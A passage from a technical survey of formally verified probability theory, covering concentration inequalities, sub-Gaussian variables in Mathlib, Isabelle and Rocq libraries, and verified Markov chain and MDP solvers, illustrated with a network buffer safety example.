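Lévy's generalized Borel–Cantelli lemma uses the same decomposition to determine whether infinitely many events in a sequence happen. Let Sₙ be an event in Fₙ for each n. Almost surely, infinitely many of the Sₙ happen exactly when the sum of the conditional probabilities P(Sₙ₊₁ | Fₙ) is infinite. The usual second Borel–Cantelli lemma requires independent events, but here each probability can depend on the past. For example, suppose a component fails at step n with probability 1/n until engineers redesign it and 1/n² afterwards, and they choose when to redesign it based on earlier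 failures. Almost surely, the component fails only finitely often if they ever redesign it, since the sum of 1/n² is finite, and infinitely often if they never do.

To prove the lemma, let M be the number of events so far minus the sum of their conditional probabilities. M is the martingale part of the count, and its steps are at most 1 in size. M tends to infinity if the count is infinite and the sum is finite, and to minus infinity if the count is finite and the sum is infinite. To exclude the first case, stop M when it first falls below −K. The stopped martingale is at least −K − 1, so it almost surely converges to a finite limit. The probability that M tends to infinity without ever falling below −K is therefore 0. Every sequence that tends to infinity stays above some −K, so the first case has probability 0. The same argument for −M excludes the second.

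The proof depends on the runs where M never falls below −K, and on those runs the stopping time is infinite. Mathlib did not yet allow infinite stopping times, so Ying and Degenne could not follow the textbook. They defined an object that was almost a stopped process and had to prove several lemmas about stopping again for it. Because of this duplication, they proposed that Mathlib allow stopping times to be infinite.

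## Bounding the chance of a large deviation

The buffer's 4.19% risk of filling assumes a gain probability of 0.4. In practice, an engineer would estimate this probability by logging the traffic for, say, 1,000 ticks and counting the gains. The estimate has to be good because the 5% claim holds only for gain probabilities up to about 0.407, and at 0.45 the buffer fills with probability 12.8%. Concentration inequalities bound the probability that a sum or an average ends up far from its expectation.

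### From Markov's inequality to Hoeffding's

Let S be the number of gains in 1,000 independent ticks with gain probability 0.4. Its expectation is 400, and the observed fraction is off by 0.05 or more if S differs from 400 by at least 50. Abhishek, Maheshwari and Gujar (2019), in *Introduction to Concentration Inequalities*, set out the standard chain of bounds, which begins with Markov's inequality. If Y is never negative and a > 0, then Y is always at least a times the indicator of Y ≥ a. Taking expectations gives

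P(Y ≥ a) ≤ E[Y]/a.

For Y = S, Markov's inequality bounds P(S ≥ 450) by 400/450, or about 89%. Chebyshev's inequality comes from applying Markov's to (S − 400)², whose expectation is the variance of S, 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 240. The probability of a deviation of 50 or more in either direction is therefore at most 240/2,500 = 9.6%.

The Chernoff bound applies Markov's inequality to an exponential. For every λ > 0,

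P(S − 400 ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt) · E[exp(λ(S − 400))].

The expectation on the right, as a function of λ, is the moment generating function of S − 400. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent ticks the expectation of that product is the product of the expectations, so it is enough to bound the moment generating function of a single tick.

Hoeffding's lemma provides that bound. If V has expectation 0 and lies between a and b, then E[exp(λV)] ≤ exp(λ²(b − a)²/8). To prove it, let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of E[exp(λV)]. Then ψ(0) = 0 and ψ′(0) = E[V] = 0. ψ″(λ) is the variance of V after multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(λV) and rescaling the probabilities to total 1. V still lies between a and b after this reweighting, so it is within (b − a)/2 of the midpoint, and its variance is at most (b − a)²/4. Integrating twice gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²(b − a)²/8.

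In the example, each tick contributes 0.6 or −0.4 to S − 400, so b − a = 1. For n ticks, the Chernoff bound becomes exp(nλ²/8 − λt). The best choice is λ = 4t/n, which gives Hoeffding's inequality:

P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/n).

With n = 1,000 and t = 50, the bound is exp(−5). The same bound holds for deviations below 400, so the observed fraction is off by 0.05 or more with probability at most 2exp(−5), about 1.35%.

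The engineer can also use Hoeffding's inequality to work out how long to log. If the true gain probability were above 0.407, the chance of seeing a fraction of 0.4 or less in n ticks would be at most exp(−2n × 0.007²). This bound falls below 1% at about 47,000 ticks, so 1,000 ticks are far too few to support the 5% claim.

### When each step depends on the past

With the controller from earlier, the probability of a gain can be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5 depending on the history, so the ticks are not independent. Azuma's inequality covers such cases by using the steps of a martingale M instead of independent variables. Suppose that, given Fₖ₋₁, the step Mₖ − Mₖ₋₁ lies in an interval of length cₖ. Hoeffding's lemma, applied to the conditional distribution, gives

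E[exp(λ(Mₖ − Mₖ₋₁)) | Fₖ₋₁] ≤ exp(λ²cₖ²/8).

Conditioning on Fₙ₋₁ therefore removes the last step from the moment generating function of Mₙ − M₀ in exchange for a factor of exp(λ²cₙ²/8). Repeating this for the earlier steps leaves only such factors, and the Chernoff bound gives

P(Mₙ − M₀ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

For the controlled buffer, let M be the number of gains so far minus the sum of their conditional probabilities. Each step of M lies in an interval of length 1, so over 1,000 ticks the count differs from that sum by 50 or more with probability at most 1.35%, whatever the controller does. (This is a bound for one fixed n. The section on certificates covers bounds that hold at all times at once.)

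McDiarmid's inequality is the better choice for a complicated function f of independent inputs. If changing the kth input changes f by at most cₖ, then f exceeds its expectation by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)). For example, changing the sender of one packet changes the number of distinct senders among 1,000 packets by at most 1, so that number is within 50 of its expectation with probability at least 98.65%, even if nobody can calculate the expectation. The inequality follows from Azuma's, because the conditional expectations E[f | Fₖ] form a martingale that starts at E[f] and ends at f.

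### Using the variance

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each variable, so its bound is loose when large values are rare. Suppose each packet is corrupt with probability 1%, independently of the others. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of 20 or more corrupt packets in 1,000 by exp(−0.2), or about 82%.

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. *Asymmetric Trading Prophets* (2026) states it for independent variables with mean 0 and absolute value at most R. If σ² is the variance of their sum, the sum is at least t with probability at most

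exp(−(t²/2)/(σ² + Rt/3)).

For the corrupt packets, σ² is 9.9 and R is 0.99, so the bound is 2.3%. For the gains, σ² is 240 and R is 0.6, so the denominator is 240 + 10 = 250 and the bound is exp(−5), the same as Hoeffding's. When each variable has a range of length 1, Bernstein's inequality gives a smaller bound than Hoeffding's whenever σ² + Rt/3 is below n/4. The two bounds are equal for the gains because n/4 is also 250.

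Freedman's inequality extends Bernstein's to martingales, where the variance of the next step can depend on the past. Let ⟨M⟩ₙ be the sum of the conditional variances of the first n steps. If no step exceeds R in size, the probability that M rises by t or more at some point up to step n and ⟨M⟩ₙ ≤ v is at most exp(−(t²/2)/(v + Rt/3)). If the corruption probability varied with the past but never exceeded 1%, the bound would again be 2.3%. If ⟨M⟩ₙ ≤ v isn't guaranteed, the user has to add the probability that ⟨M⟩ₙ exceeds v. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) derives the inequality by subtracting a variance term from λM, which makes the exponential of the difference a supermartingale.

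### Why the normal approximation gives no guarantee

The central limit theorem gives a much smaller estimate than Hoeffding's bound of 1.35%. The standard deviation of S is √240 ≈ 15.5, so a deviation of 50 is 3.23 standard deviations, and a normal variable deviates at least that far with probability 0.125%. The exact probability is about 0.14%, so the approximation is close but slightly too low to be an upper bound.

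The normal approximation can also be very wrong. Suppose a fault occurs at each of 1,000 ticks with probability 0.001. The probability of ten or more faults is about one in ten million, but the normal approximation gives about 10⁻¹⁹, which is a trillion times too small. The theorem is still correct, because it states only that the approximation becomes exact as n tends to infinity and does not bound the error at n = 1,000.

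The Berry–Esseen theorem adds an error bound that shrinks like 1/√n. For the 1,000 ticks of traffic, this bound is about 1.6 percentage points in each tail, which is more than Hoeffding's entire bound.

*A formally verified proof of the Central Limit Theorem*, by Avigad, Hölzl and Serafin, describes an Isabelle proof that uses characteristic functions, E[exp(itX)]. For a sum of n independent copies of X with mean 0 and variance σ², divided by √n, the characteristic function is approximately (1 − σ²t²/(2n))ⁿ. This tends to exp(−σ²t²/2), the characteristic function of a normal variable. Degenne's Lean proof came later and, according to Reservoir's *clt*, still assumed Prokhorov's theorem in June 2025. Mathlib now has the one-dimensional case, documented in *Central limit theorem*. Both formal statements describe only the limit, so neither can be used to prove a safety bound for a given n.

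### Sub-Gaussian variables in Mathlib

Mathlib organizes Hoeffding's and Azuma's inequalities around one definition. A variable is sub-Gaussian with parameter c if its moment generating function is at most that of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance c:

```
structure HasSubgaussianMGF            -- "X is sub-Gaussian with parameter c"
    (X : Ω → ℝ) (c : ℝ≥0)              --   under the measure P means that,
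    (P : Measure Ω) : Prop where       --   for every real t,
  integrable_exp_mul :                 -- exp(tX) has a finite expectation, and
    ∀ t, Integrable (fun ω ↦ exp (t * X ω)) P
  mgf_le :                             -- that expectation is at most exp(ct²/2).
    ∀ t, mgf X P t ≤ exp (c * t ^ 2 / 2)
```

The first condition is essential because Mathlib sets the integral of a non-integrable function to 0. If exp(tX) had an infinite expectation for every t other than 0, the moment generating function of X would be 0 at all those t. The second condition would then hold even with c = 0, so without the first condition, a variable with extremely heavy tails would count as sub-Gaussian.

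Other authors use the name "sub-Gaussian" for different conditions. Mathlib's *Sub-Gaussian random variables* lists five definitions, which are equivalent for variables with mean 0, up to constant factors in the parameter. Mathlib so far implements only the one above, which suits the Chernoff bound best. Anyone who takes a parameter from a paper should check which definition it uses, because a wrong constant changes the exponent of the final bound.

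Hoeffding's lemma gives a variable with mean 0 and values in [a, b] the sub-Gaussian parameter ((b − a)/2)², which is 1/4 for one tick of traffic. Parameters of independent variables add, so the sum over 1,000 ticks has parameter 250. For a deviation of t = 50, the Chernoff bound exp(−t²/(2c)) is then exp(−2,500/500) = exp(−5), or about 0.7%. Without independence, Mathlib's general rule gives the sum of two variables the parameter (√c₁ + √c₂)². Over 1,000 ticks the parameter becomes 250,000, and the resulting bound of 99.5% is useless.

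Azuma's inequality needs a conditional version of the sub-Gaussian definition. Degenne notes that textbooks almost never state one and expect readers to replace expectations with conditional expectations. He defined sub-Gaussian variables with respect to a Markov kernel κ and a measure ν on its inputs, by requiring the bound under κ(x) for ν-almost every x. A constant kernel gives the ordinary definition, and `condExpKernel` gives the conditional one, so one proof of each lemma covers both definitions. He originally required exp(tX) to be integrable only under κ(x) for almost every x. This was not enough to prove that the sum of two steps is sub-Gaussian, so he now requires integrability under the composition of κ and ν.

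The proof of Azuma's inequality relies on that two-step lemma. If X is known at time k and has parameter c₁, and Y is conditionally sub-Gaussian given Fₖ with parameter c₂, then X + Y has parameter c₁ + c₂. Induction gives the parameter of a sum of n steps, and the Chernoff bound finishes the proof. As of April 2026, Mathlib stated the theorem for conditionally sub-Gaussian steps. For steps known only to be bounded, the user must first apply Hoeffding's lemma to the conditional distribution for almost every outcome. Like `condExpKernel`, the theorem requires Ω to be standard Borel.

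*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) uses the same definition to bound the chance that at least one of several sub-Gaussian variables is large by the sum of their individual bounds. For 20 network links, the bound is 27% with 1,000 logged ticks per link and 0.18% with 2,000.

### What Isabelle and Rocq have

Isabelle has the widest range of inequalities for independent variables. Its standard probability library includes Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities. Karayel and Tan (2023), in *Concentration Inequalities*, added Bernstein's, McDiarmid's and several others. They derive Bernstein's inequality from Bennett's, a slightly sharper bound of the same kind. The February 2026 version lists neither Azuma's inequality nor Freedman's.

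Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues wanted to certify election audits, in which officials check a random sample of paper ballots. In *Formalizing Concentration Inequalities in Rocq* (2025), they proved the basic concentration inequalities and a sampling theorem. The theorem covers n independent trials with success probability p. For θ < p, the observed fraction of successes is within θ of p with probability at least 1 − δ if n ≥ (3/θ²) · ln(2/δ). For θ = 0.05 and δ = 1.35%, this requires 6,000 trials, six times as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires. In September 2025 the theorem was still a proposed addition to MathComp-Analysis.

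Much of the Rocq work went into automation. The proof of the sampling theorem needs e² ≤ 8, which Affeldt and colleagues first proved in about 100 lines. The CoqInterval tool, which calculates with intervals that provably contain the true values, proves it in one line. A safety proof has many such steps, since even a simple numerical bound like 2exp(−5) < 1.4% needs a formal proof.

This table combines the lists from Mathlib, the Isabelle developments and the Rocq project. A dash means the inequality is not on those lists.

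| Inequality | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, Chebyshev, Chernoff | Mathlib | standard library | MathComp-Analysis |
| Hoeffding | Mathlib | Archive of Formal Proofs | – |
| Azuma | Mathlib | – | – |
| McDiarmid | separate repository | Archive of Formal Proofs | – |
| Efron–Stein | separate repository | Archive of Formal Proofs | – |
| Bernstein | – | Archive of Formal Proofs | – |
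| Freedman | – | – | – |

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) proves McDiarmid's inequality in Lean. The paper credits the Rocq project with Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities as well, but the project's own slides list neither. *AI4SLT* (2026) contains the Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of independent variables, along with concentration results for functions of normal variables.

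### A verified algorithm for counting distinct senders

Suppose a network device must count its different senders but cannot store every address. The CVM algorithm, which Chakraborty, Vinodchandran and Meel published in 2022, keeps a short list of addresses and a probability p that starts at 1. For each packet, it puts the sender on the list with probability p and otherwise removes the sender if it is already there. When the list reaches n addresses, the algorithm drops each with probability 1/2 and halves p. In the unlikely case that none is dropped, it stops without an answer. At the end, it estimates the number of senders by dividing the length of the list by p. For a million packets, a list of about 24,000 addresses is enough for the estimate to be within 10% of the true number with probability 99%.

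Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, because whether one sender is on the list affects when p is halved, and therefore whether the others are on the list. The first published proof wrongly claimed independence, and its authors later corrected it. Karayel, Watt and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of the CVM Algorithm with a Functional Probabilistic Invariant*, formalized both the corrected proof and a shorter one of their own in Isabelle.

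Their proof goes back to the Chernoff bound. Let Xₛ be 1 if sender s is on the list and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is the sum of Xₛ/p over all senders. Once s has appeared, the expectation of Xₛ/p is always 1, because each halving gives a listed sender an even chance of being dropped and doubles its weight if it stays. To bound large errors, Karayel and colleagues show by induction over the algorithm's steps that, for every nonnegative concave function h,

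E[∏ h(Xₛ/p)] ≤ h(1)ᵐ, where m is the number of distinct senders.

The Chernoff bound needs this for an exponential, which is convex. They therefore consider only runs in which p stays at or above some q, so Xₛ/p never exceeds 1/q. On the interval from 0 to 1/q, the straight line through the exponential's endpoints lies above it, and a straight line is concave. Replacing the exponential with this line gives an exponentially small bound. They show separately that p rarely falls below q.

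This proof took 1,003 lines of Isabelle, compared with 2,634 for the original argument, which transforms the algorithm step by step into one with independent coin flips. It also led to a better algorithm, which drops a fixed number of randomly chosen addresses whenever the list is full. The new version always returns an estimate, and the expected value of that estimate is exactly the number of distinct senders. Its drops are dependent, since keeping one address makes keeping the others less likely. To handle this, the team formalized a theory of negatively associated variables, which includes a version of Hoeffding's inequality that does not require independence.

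## Computing with Markov chains and decision processes

Concentration inequalities are most useful when a probability is too hard to calculate, but for a process with few states, calculating it is often feasible. The buffer is a Markov chain, so its next state depends on the past only through the present one. Its 4.19% risk of filling came from the martingale 1.5^X, which took some ingenuity to find. A computer can get the same number by solving nine linear equations, one for each running state. The formal proof must then show that the solution of these equations is the probability in the safety claim.

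### Chains in Isabelle

Isabelle has an extensive library for this. Hölzl, in *Markov chains and Markov decision processes in Isabelle/HOL*, describes a chain by a function that gives each state a distribution over next states. The buffer takes three lines:

```
buffer x =                              (* From x items, the buffer *)
  (if x = 0 ∨ x = 10 then return_pmf x  (* stays put if empty or full, *)
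   else map_pmf (λup. if up then x + 1 else x - 1) (bernoulli_pmf (2/5)))

(* and otherwise gains with probability 2/5. *)
```

The type `pmf` contains only distributions that put all their probability on countably many points, so users don't have to check measurability conditions. The state space can be infinite.

Hölzl constructs the trajectory measure by drawing, at every time step, a next state for each state the chain could be in. For a run starting at state 3, the first step's draw for 3 gives the next state, the second step's draw for that state gives the one after, and so on. The draws are independent, so an infinite product measure is enough. He took this route because Isabelle did not yet have the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem.

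Later proofs do not need the construction. They use one rule: the expectation of a function of the run, starting from s, is the average over the next state t of its expectation when the run goes to t and continues from there. Hölzl proves that only one family of probability measures obeys this rule. If h(x) is the probability of filling from x items, the rule gives

h(x) = 0.4 h(x + 1) + 0.6 h(x − 1) for x from 1 to 9, with h(10) = 1 and h(0) = h(0).

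The last equation holds for any h, so there are many solutions, including h = 1 everywhere. By Hölzl's theorem, the right one is the smallest nonnegative solution, which has h(0) = 0 and h(3) = 2,432/58,025, or 4.19%.

Some questions about a chain depend only on which moves are possible. If a chain visits a state infinitely often, it almost surely makes every possible move from that state infinitely often. Hölzl deduces that a chain almost surely reaches a set B if B always remains reachable and the chain can visit only finitely many states before reaching it. The expected time to reach B is then also finite. It is always possible for the buffer to empty, so it almost surely stops, and this time the proof needs no arithmetic.

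Textbooks usually define a Markov chain as a process whose conditional probabilities depend only on the latest state and are the same at every tick. Hölzl proves this definition equivalent to his. According to Hölzl, an earlier formalization by Liu and colleagues in the proof assistant HOL4 compares the conditional probabilities at different ticks without requiring that the chain can be in the given state at those ticks. The buffer cannot hold 3 items after one tick, so it would not be a Markov chain under that definition.

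### Convergence to a stationary distribution

Suppose the buffer has unlimited places and keeps running when it is empty, so that a loss at 0 leaves it at 0. It will almost surely exceed any given level eventually. Its likely level a long time from now is more useful to know.

A distribution N of the buffer's contents is stationary if it stays the same after the next tick. For this buffer, N(n) = (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ, because this makes moves from n to n + 1 as likely as moves from n + 1 to n: 0.4 N(n) = 0.6 N(n + 1). Hölzl proves that the probability of holding n items at tick t tends to N(n) as t grows, from any start, provided the chain is aperiodic and can get from every state to every other. The probability of holding 10 or more items therefore tends to (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%.

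A chain is aperiodic if the numbers of ticks in which it can return to a state have no common divisor above 1. A chain that alternates between A and B is not aperiodic, because it is in its starting state at every even tick and never at an odd one, so its distribution never settles. The unlimited buffer is aperiodic because it can stay at 0 for a tick.

The proof uses two independent copies of the chain, one from the given start and one from a state drawn from N. Because the chain is aperiodic, the pair can reach every combination of states, and the copies almost surely meet. After they meet, their futures have the same distribution. The second copy has distribution N at every step, so the first copy's probabilities differ from N by at most the probability that the two have not yet met.

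The stationary distribution also gives return times. The expected time between visits to n is 1/N(n), which is 3 ticks for an empty buffer and about 173 ticks for one with 10 items. If gains and losses were equally likely, the expected time to empty would be infinite, as in the earlier example, so there would be no stationary distribution.

### An address protocol of any size

Probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM, calculate probabilities automatically, but usually for one fixed model at a time. A proof can cover a system of any size. *Interactive verification of Markov chains* (Hölzl and Nipkow, 2012) gives such a proof for ZeroConf, a protocol by which a laptop or printer picks its own address on a local network.

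The new device picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and asks whether anyone is using it. If it gets an answer, it starts again with another address. If N + 1 requests in a row go unanswered, it keeps the address. Let q be the probability that the address is taken and p the probability that a request or its answer gets lost. A collision requires a taken address and N + 1 losses in a row, so the probability e of ending in a collision satisfies

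e = q · (pᴺ⁺¹ + (1 − pᴺ⁺¹) · e), which gives e = q pᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − q(1 − pᴺ⁺¹)).

Isabelle accepts this for every N and for all p and q strictly between 0 and 1. With 16 hosts, three requests and 1% losses, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The paper prints a proved bound of 10⁻¹³ for the same inputs, so the formal theorem presumably uses different inputs. Hölzl and Nipkow also proved that a run takes at most 7 milliseconds on average, even if repairing a collision takes an hour. The study took a couple of days and about 260 lines.

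A second study, of the Crowds protocol, took a couple of weeks and about 1,060 lines. Crowds hides who is contacting a server by sending each request through randomly chosen users. Each one forwards the request to another random user with probability f and otherwise to the server. Suppose H of the J users are honest and the others are spies. If a request reaches a spy, the first spy received it directly from the original sender with probability 1 − f(H − 1)/J. For 100 users, 10 spies and f = 0.8, this is 28.8%.

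### When an agent chooses

In a Markov decision process, each state offers several actions, and each action has its own distribution over next states. Suppose an operator can throttle the buffer at any tick, which again lowers the probability of a gain to 0.2. Each policy gives its own trajectory measure, so a cautious safety claim bounds the probability of failure under every policy.

Hölzl proves that the maximum and minimum probabilities of reaching a target are again the smallest solutions of a system of equations, now with a maximum or minimum over the actions. He also proves that, in a finite process, some policy that depends only on the current state attains the maximum. For the buffer, the risk is highest (4.19%) if the operator never throttles and lowest (0.006%) if the operator always does. If blocked senders try again, as in the earlier controller example, the state must also include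 whether the last tick was throttled.

### How value iteration misleads

Large models have millions of such equations. Value iteration, the usual way to solve them, starts with the value 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. Each round replaces the value of every non-target state with the average of its successors' values under the best or worst action. After n rounds, a state's value is the probability of reaching the target within n ticks.

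The values approach the true probability from below, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. Many programs stop when a round changes the values very little. For example, a device might at each tick stay unchanged with probability 0.998, succeed permanently with probability 0.001, or fail permanently with probability 0.001. By symmetry, it eventually fails with probability 0.5. After n rounds the calculated failure probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.998ⁿ), and the next round adds 0.001 × 0.998ⁿ. A program that stops when a round adds less than 0.0005 stops after 348 rounds and reports a failure probability of 0.25.

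If each round multiplies the remaining error by c, the error left after a round is c/(1 − c) times the change made in that round. Here c is 0.998, so the error is 499 times the change.

In problems with discounted rewards, c is known in advance. If a reward t ticks away counts for 0.95ᵗ of its value, then c is 0.95, so each round multiplies the error by at most 0.95 and the remaining error is at most 19 times the latest change. The first verified solvers were for problems of this kind. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved conditions under which optimal policies exist and verified programs that find good ones. One of these programs uses policy iteration, which calculates the value of a policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats. Vajjha and colleagues had already verified value and policy iteration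 for discounted rewards in Rocq, but they did not produce a practical program.

The proofs build on Hölzl's library. Isabelle's automation worked poorly on infinite sums and integrals, according to *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022), an earlier version of the work. Each calculation required a separate proof that the sum or integral was well defined.

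Discounting is reasonable for money but rarely for safety, because with a factor of 0.95, a failure 100 ticks away counts for 0.6% as much as one now. The probability that the buffer ever fills is not discounted, so computing it requires a different stopping rule.

### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice. The second run starts from 1 everywhere except in states that can never reach the target, which start at 0. Its values approach the true probability from above. For the device, the two runs give:

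| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 348 | 0.251 | 0.749 |
| 1,000 | 0.432 | 0.568 |
| 3,451 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |

After 348 rounds, the width of the interval makes it obvious that the answer is still poor.

When an agent chooses the actions, the upper bound may not converge to the true value. Suppose an operator can leave a faulty device alone, which changes nothing, or restart it, which destroys it with probability 0.3 and otherwise repairs it for good. The greatest possible risk of destruction is 0.3, but its upper bound starts at 1 and stays there in every round because the operator can leave the device alone. The least possible risk is 0, because the operator can leave the device alone forever, but its upper bound never falls below 0.3.

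The remedy is to simplify the process first. To compute the greatest risk, one takes each group of states in which the agent can stay forever, merges it into a single state, and deletes the option of staying. To compute the least risk, one gives each such group the value 0, unless it is the target.

Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, verified both the simplification and the iteration in Isabelle. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability, and let I be a number of ticks within which the simplified process can always come to rest, whatever the agent does. Then the process comes to rest in every I ticks with probability at least η^I, so after nI rounds the bounds differ by at most (1 − η^I)ⁿ. For the device, η = 0.001 and I = 1, so the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.001 after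 6,905 rounds, twice as many as needed.

This theorem assumes exact arithmetic, which is too slow for large models. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds each result to the nearest available number, which could push a lower bound above the true value. Kohlen and colleagues therefore round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The values must not be negative, because −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 × 1.

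They proved that the resulting low-level code always returns correct bounds. The proof allows the loop to stop after any round, so a bad stopping rule can make the interval too wide but not wrong. They did not prove that the rounded bounds converge. They built the code into the model checker mcsta and found it competitive with the best unverified tools.

Kohlen and colleagues report that mcsta's own, unverified implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards never finishes on some inputs. They also found that the published pseudocode of another method omits a detail that matters in only one of 78 benchmark models.

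### Checking the answer instead of the solver

One can also leave the solver unverified and check its answer. An upper bound on the greatest risk needs only a function u on the states that is 1 at the target and between 0 and 1 elsewhere, such that for every state and action, the average of u over the next states is at most u at the current state. Value iteration from below starts at or below u, and this inequality keeps it there in every round, so the greatest risk is at most u.

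The earlier risk formula u(x) = (1.5ˣ − 1)/56.665 works for the buffer, with exact fractions in place of the decimals. Throttling only lowers the average of u, because u increases with x. Comparing a few fractions proves that the risk from 3 items is at most about 4.19%, whatever the operator does.

A lower bound needs both the reversed inequality and a rank for each state, which bounds the number of steps to the target. States with infinite rank must have the value 0. The reversed inequality is not enough on its own, because the function that is 1 everywhere satisfies it even though an empty buffer never fills. For the buffer, the rank is 10 − x, or infinity at 0.

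Hölzl's library already had a verified checker for upper bounds on the greatest probability and lower bounds on the least. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) added lower bounds on the greatest probability, upper bounds on the least, and expected rewards. A lower bound on the greatest probability is harder to certify because the agent can stall. Leaving the faulty device alone preserves any value, so its operator could use that action to justify a value of 1. The certificates prevent this by letting the rank count only steps whose action achieves the claimed value. Restarting achieves only 0.3, so the checker rejects the value 1.

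Chatterjee and colleagues extended the model checker Storm to produce these certificates. Rounding errors often violated the inequalities by tiny amounts. Chatterjee and colleagues reduced this problem by rounding in the safe direction and by moving each value only part of the way to its new one. With 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per problem, their two main methods, exact policy iteration and interval iteration with both corrections, together certified 396 of about 440 benchmark problems to a relative precision of one in a million.

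The verified checker usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million states, and it spent much of that time reading the file. Producing certificates for models with more than 10 million states usually exceeded the time limit. Checking certificates also helped the team find bugs in their additions to Storm.

A verified checker is more flexible, because programmers can change the solver without redoing a proof. But its guarantee covers only the table of probabilities it receives. In this project, the program that turns a model description into that table is unverified, as are the steps that write and read the file. If the program translated a gain probability of 0.4 as 0.04, the certificate would be valid for the wrong buffer.

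### Chains in continuous time

Packets can arrive at any time, so a continuous-time Markov chain gives each possible move from x to z a rate R(x, z), the expected number of times it happens per unit of time spent in x. Suppose the buffer gains items at a rate of 4 per second and loses them at a rate of 6 per second. The chain waits in each state for an exponentially distributed time with rate 10, or 0.1 seconds on average, and then gains an item with probability 4/10 or loses one with probability 6/10.

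One can also picture two independent alarm clocks, one for a gain and one for a loss, where the first to ring determines the move. *Markov Processes in Isabelle/HOL* (Hölzl, 2017) proves that the two descriptions agree. The probability that neither clock has rung by time t is e^(−4t) × e^(−6t) = e^(−10t), so the waiting time again has rate 10.

The jumps follow the same chain as the original buffer, so the risk of filling is still 4.19%, and the expected running time of 12.9 ticks becomes 1.29 seconds. The waiting times matter for claims with a deadline, such as a bound on the probability that the buffer fills within half a second.

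Hölzl builds the continuous-time chain from a discrete-time process whose state pairs the time of the latest jump with the state it led to. This process needs a continuous state space, so he first formalized discrete-time Markov processes on arbitrary measurable spaces, using the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. He requires every state to have a positive total rate, so a chain cannot stop. To model a full buffer, the user can add a second "full" state and let the chain alternate between the two.

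A chain with infinitely many states can explode, making infinitely many jumps in a finite time, after which it is in none of its states. Suppose an unlimited buffer fills faster the more items it holds, moving from n to n + 1 items at rate 2ⁿ per second. Starting from 0, the waits average 1 second, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The expected total wait is 2 seconds, so the total wait is almost surely finite.

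This can make a safety claim misleading. Let p_xy(t) be the probability that a chain started in state x is in state y at time t. Hölzl defines it so that a run that has exploded by time t does not count as being in any state y. For the exploding buffer, the probability of "more than 1,000 items at time t" tends to 0 as t grows, because nearly every run has exploded by then. An auditor should ask for a proof that the chain does not explode. The proof is easy if the total rates have a common upper bound, as they do in every finite chain.

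The backward equation describes how p changes with time:

p′_xy(t) = Σ R(x, z) p_zy(t) − E(x) p_xy(t), summed over z, where E(x) is the total rate out of x.

Hölzl derives it by splitting the runs by the time of their first jump, which gives an integral equation, and then differentiating. Suppose a network link fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour and repairs finish at a rate of 1 per hour. If the link works at time 0, the solution for the probability that it is down after t hours is (0.001/1.001)(1 − e^(−1.001t)), which levels off at about 0.1%.

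The formalization proves that p satisfies the equation, but not that p is the only solution. Someone who solves the equation still has to prove that the result is p. For finite chains, Hölzl expected this to follow easily from existing Isabelle work on differential equations.

The Archive's entry *Markov Models* (Hölzl and Nipkow, 2025) contains both kinds of chain, decision processes and the two protocol studies. Hölzl had not moved the results on recurrence and stationary distributions to the more general state spaces when he published the continuous-time work.

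### What Lean has

Mathlib has the foundations (kernels and `traj`) but much less theory specific to Markov chains. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025), a project on neural networks with random updates, needed a proof that finite chains converge. It found none in Mathlib and supplied the first proof of the Perron–Frobenius theorem in Lean 4.

The Perron–Frobenius theorem concerns square matrices with no negative entries. Such a matrix is irreducible if, in the graph of its positive entries, every state can reach every other. An irreducible matrix has a positive eigenvalue r with a strictly positive eigenvector, which is unique up to scaling. For a matrix of transition probabilities whose columns add up to 1, r is 1, and scaling the eigenvector so that its entries add up to 1 gives the unique stationary distribution. If the chain is also aperiodic, its distribution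 converges to the stationary one from any start. The matrix proof applies only to finite chains, while Hölzl's proof, which uses two copies of the chain, also covers infinite chains that have a stationary distribution.

Continuous-time chains need a variant of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, because their rate matrices have negative entries on the diagonal. A matrix whose off-diagonal entries are all nonnegative is called a Metzler matrix. *Occupation counts of rarely switching Markov chains* (October 2026) reports that Mathlib has no Perron–Frobenius theorem for irreducible Metzler matrices. Its Lean proofs therefore assume a positive eigenvector where they need one, and its results about limits are not in Lean. The variant has a short proof from the ordinary theorem, because adding a large enough multiple of the identity matrix makes every entry nonnegative without changing the eigenvectors.

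Researchers who publish on finite Markov chains now often write their own Lean proofs. *What the occupation law of a finite Markov chain determines* (November 2026) comes with a Lean library and a script that checks that every theorem uses only the three standard axioms. Such files support one paper's results, and the next author may have to prove the same basic facts again.

A Lean user can build a continuous-time chain as Hölzl did, by applying `traj` to pairs of a jump time and a state. They would still need to prove the Markov property and the backward equation, unless a separate repository already contains those proofs.

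## Checking a supermartingale certificate

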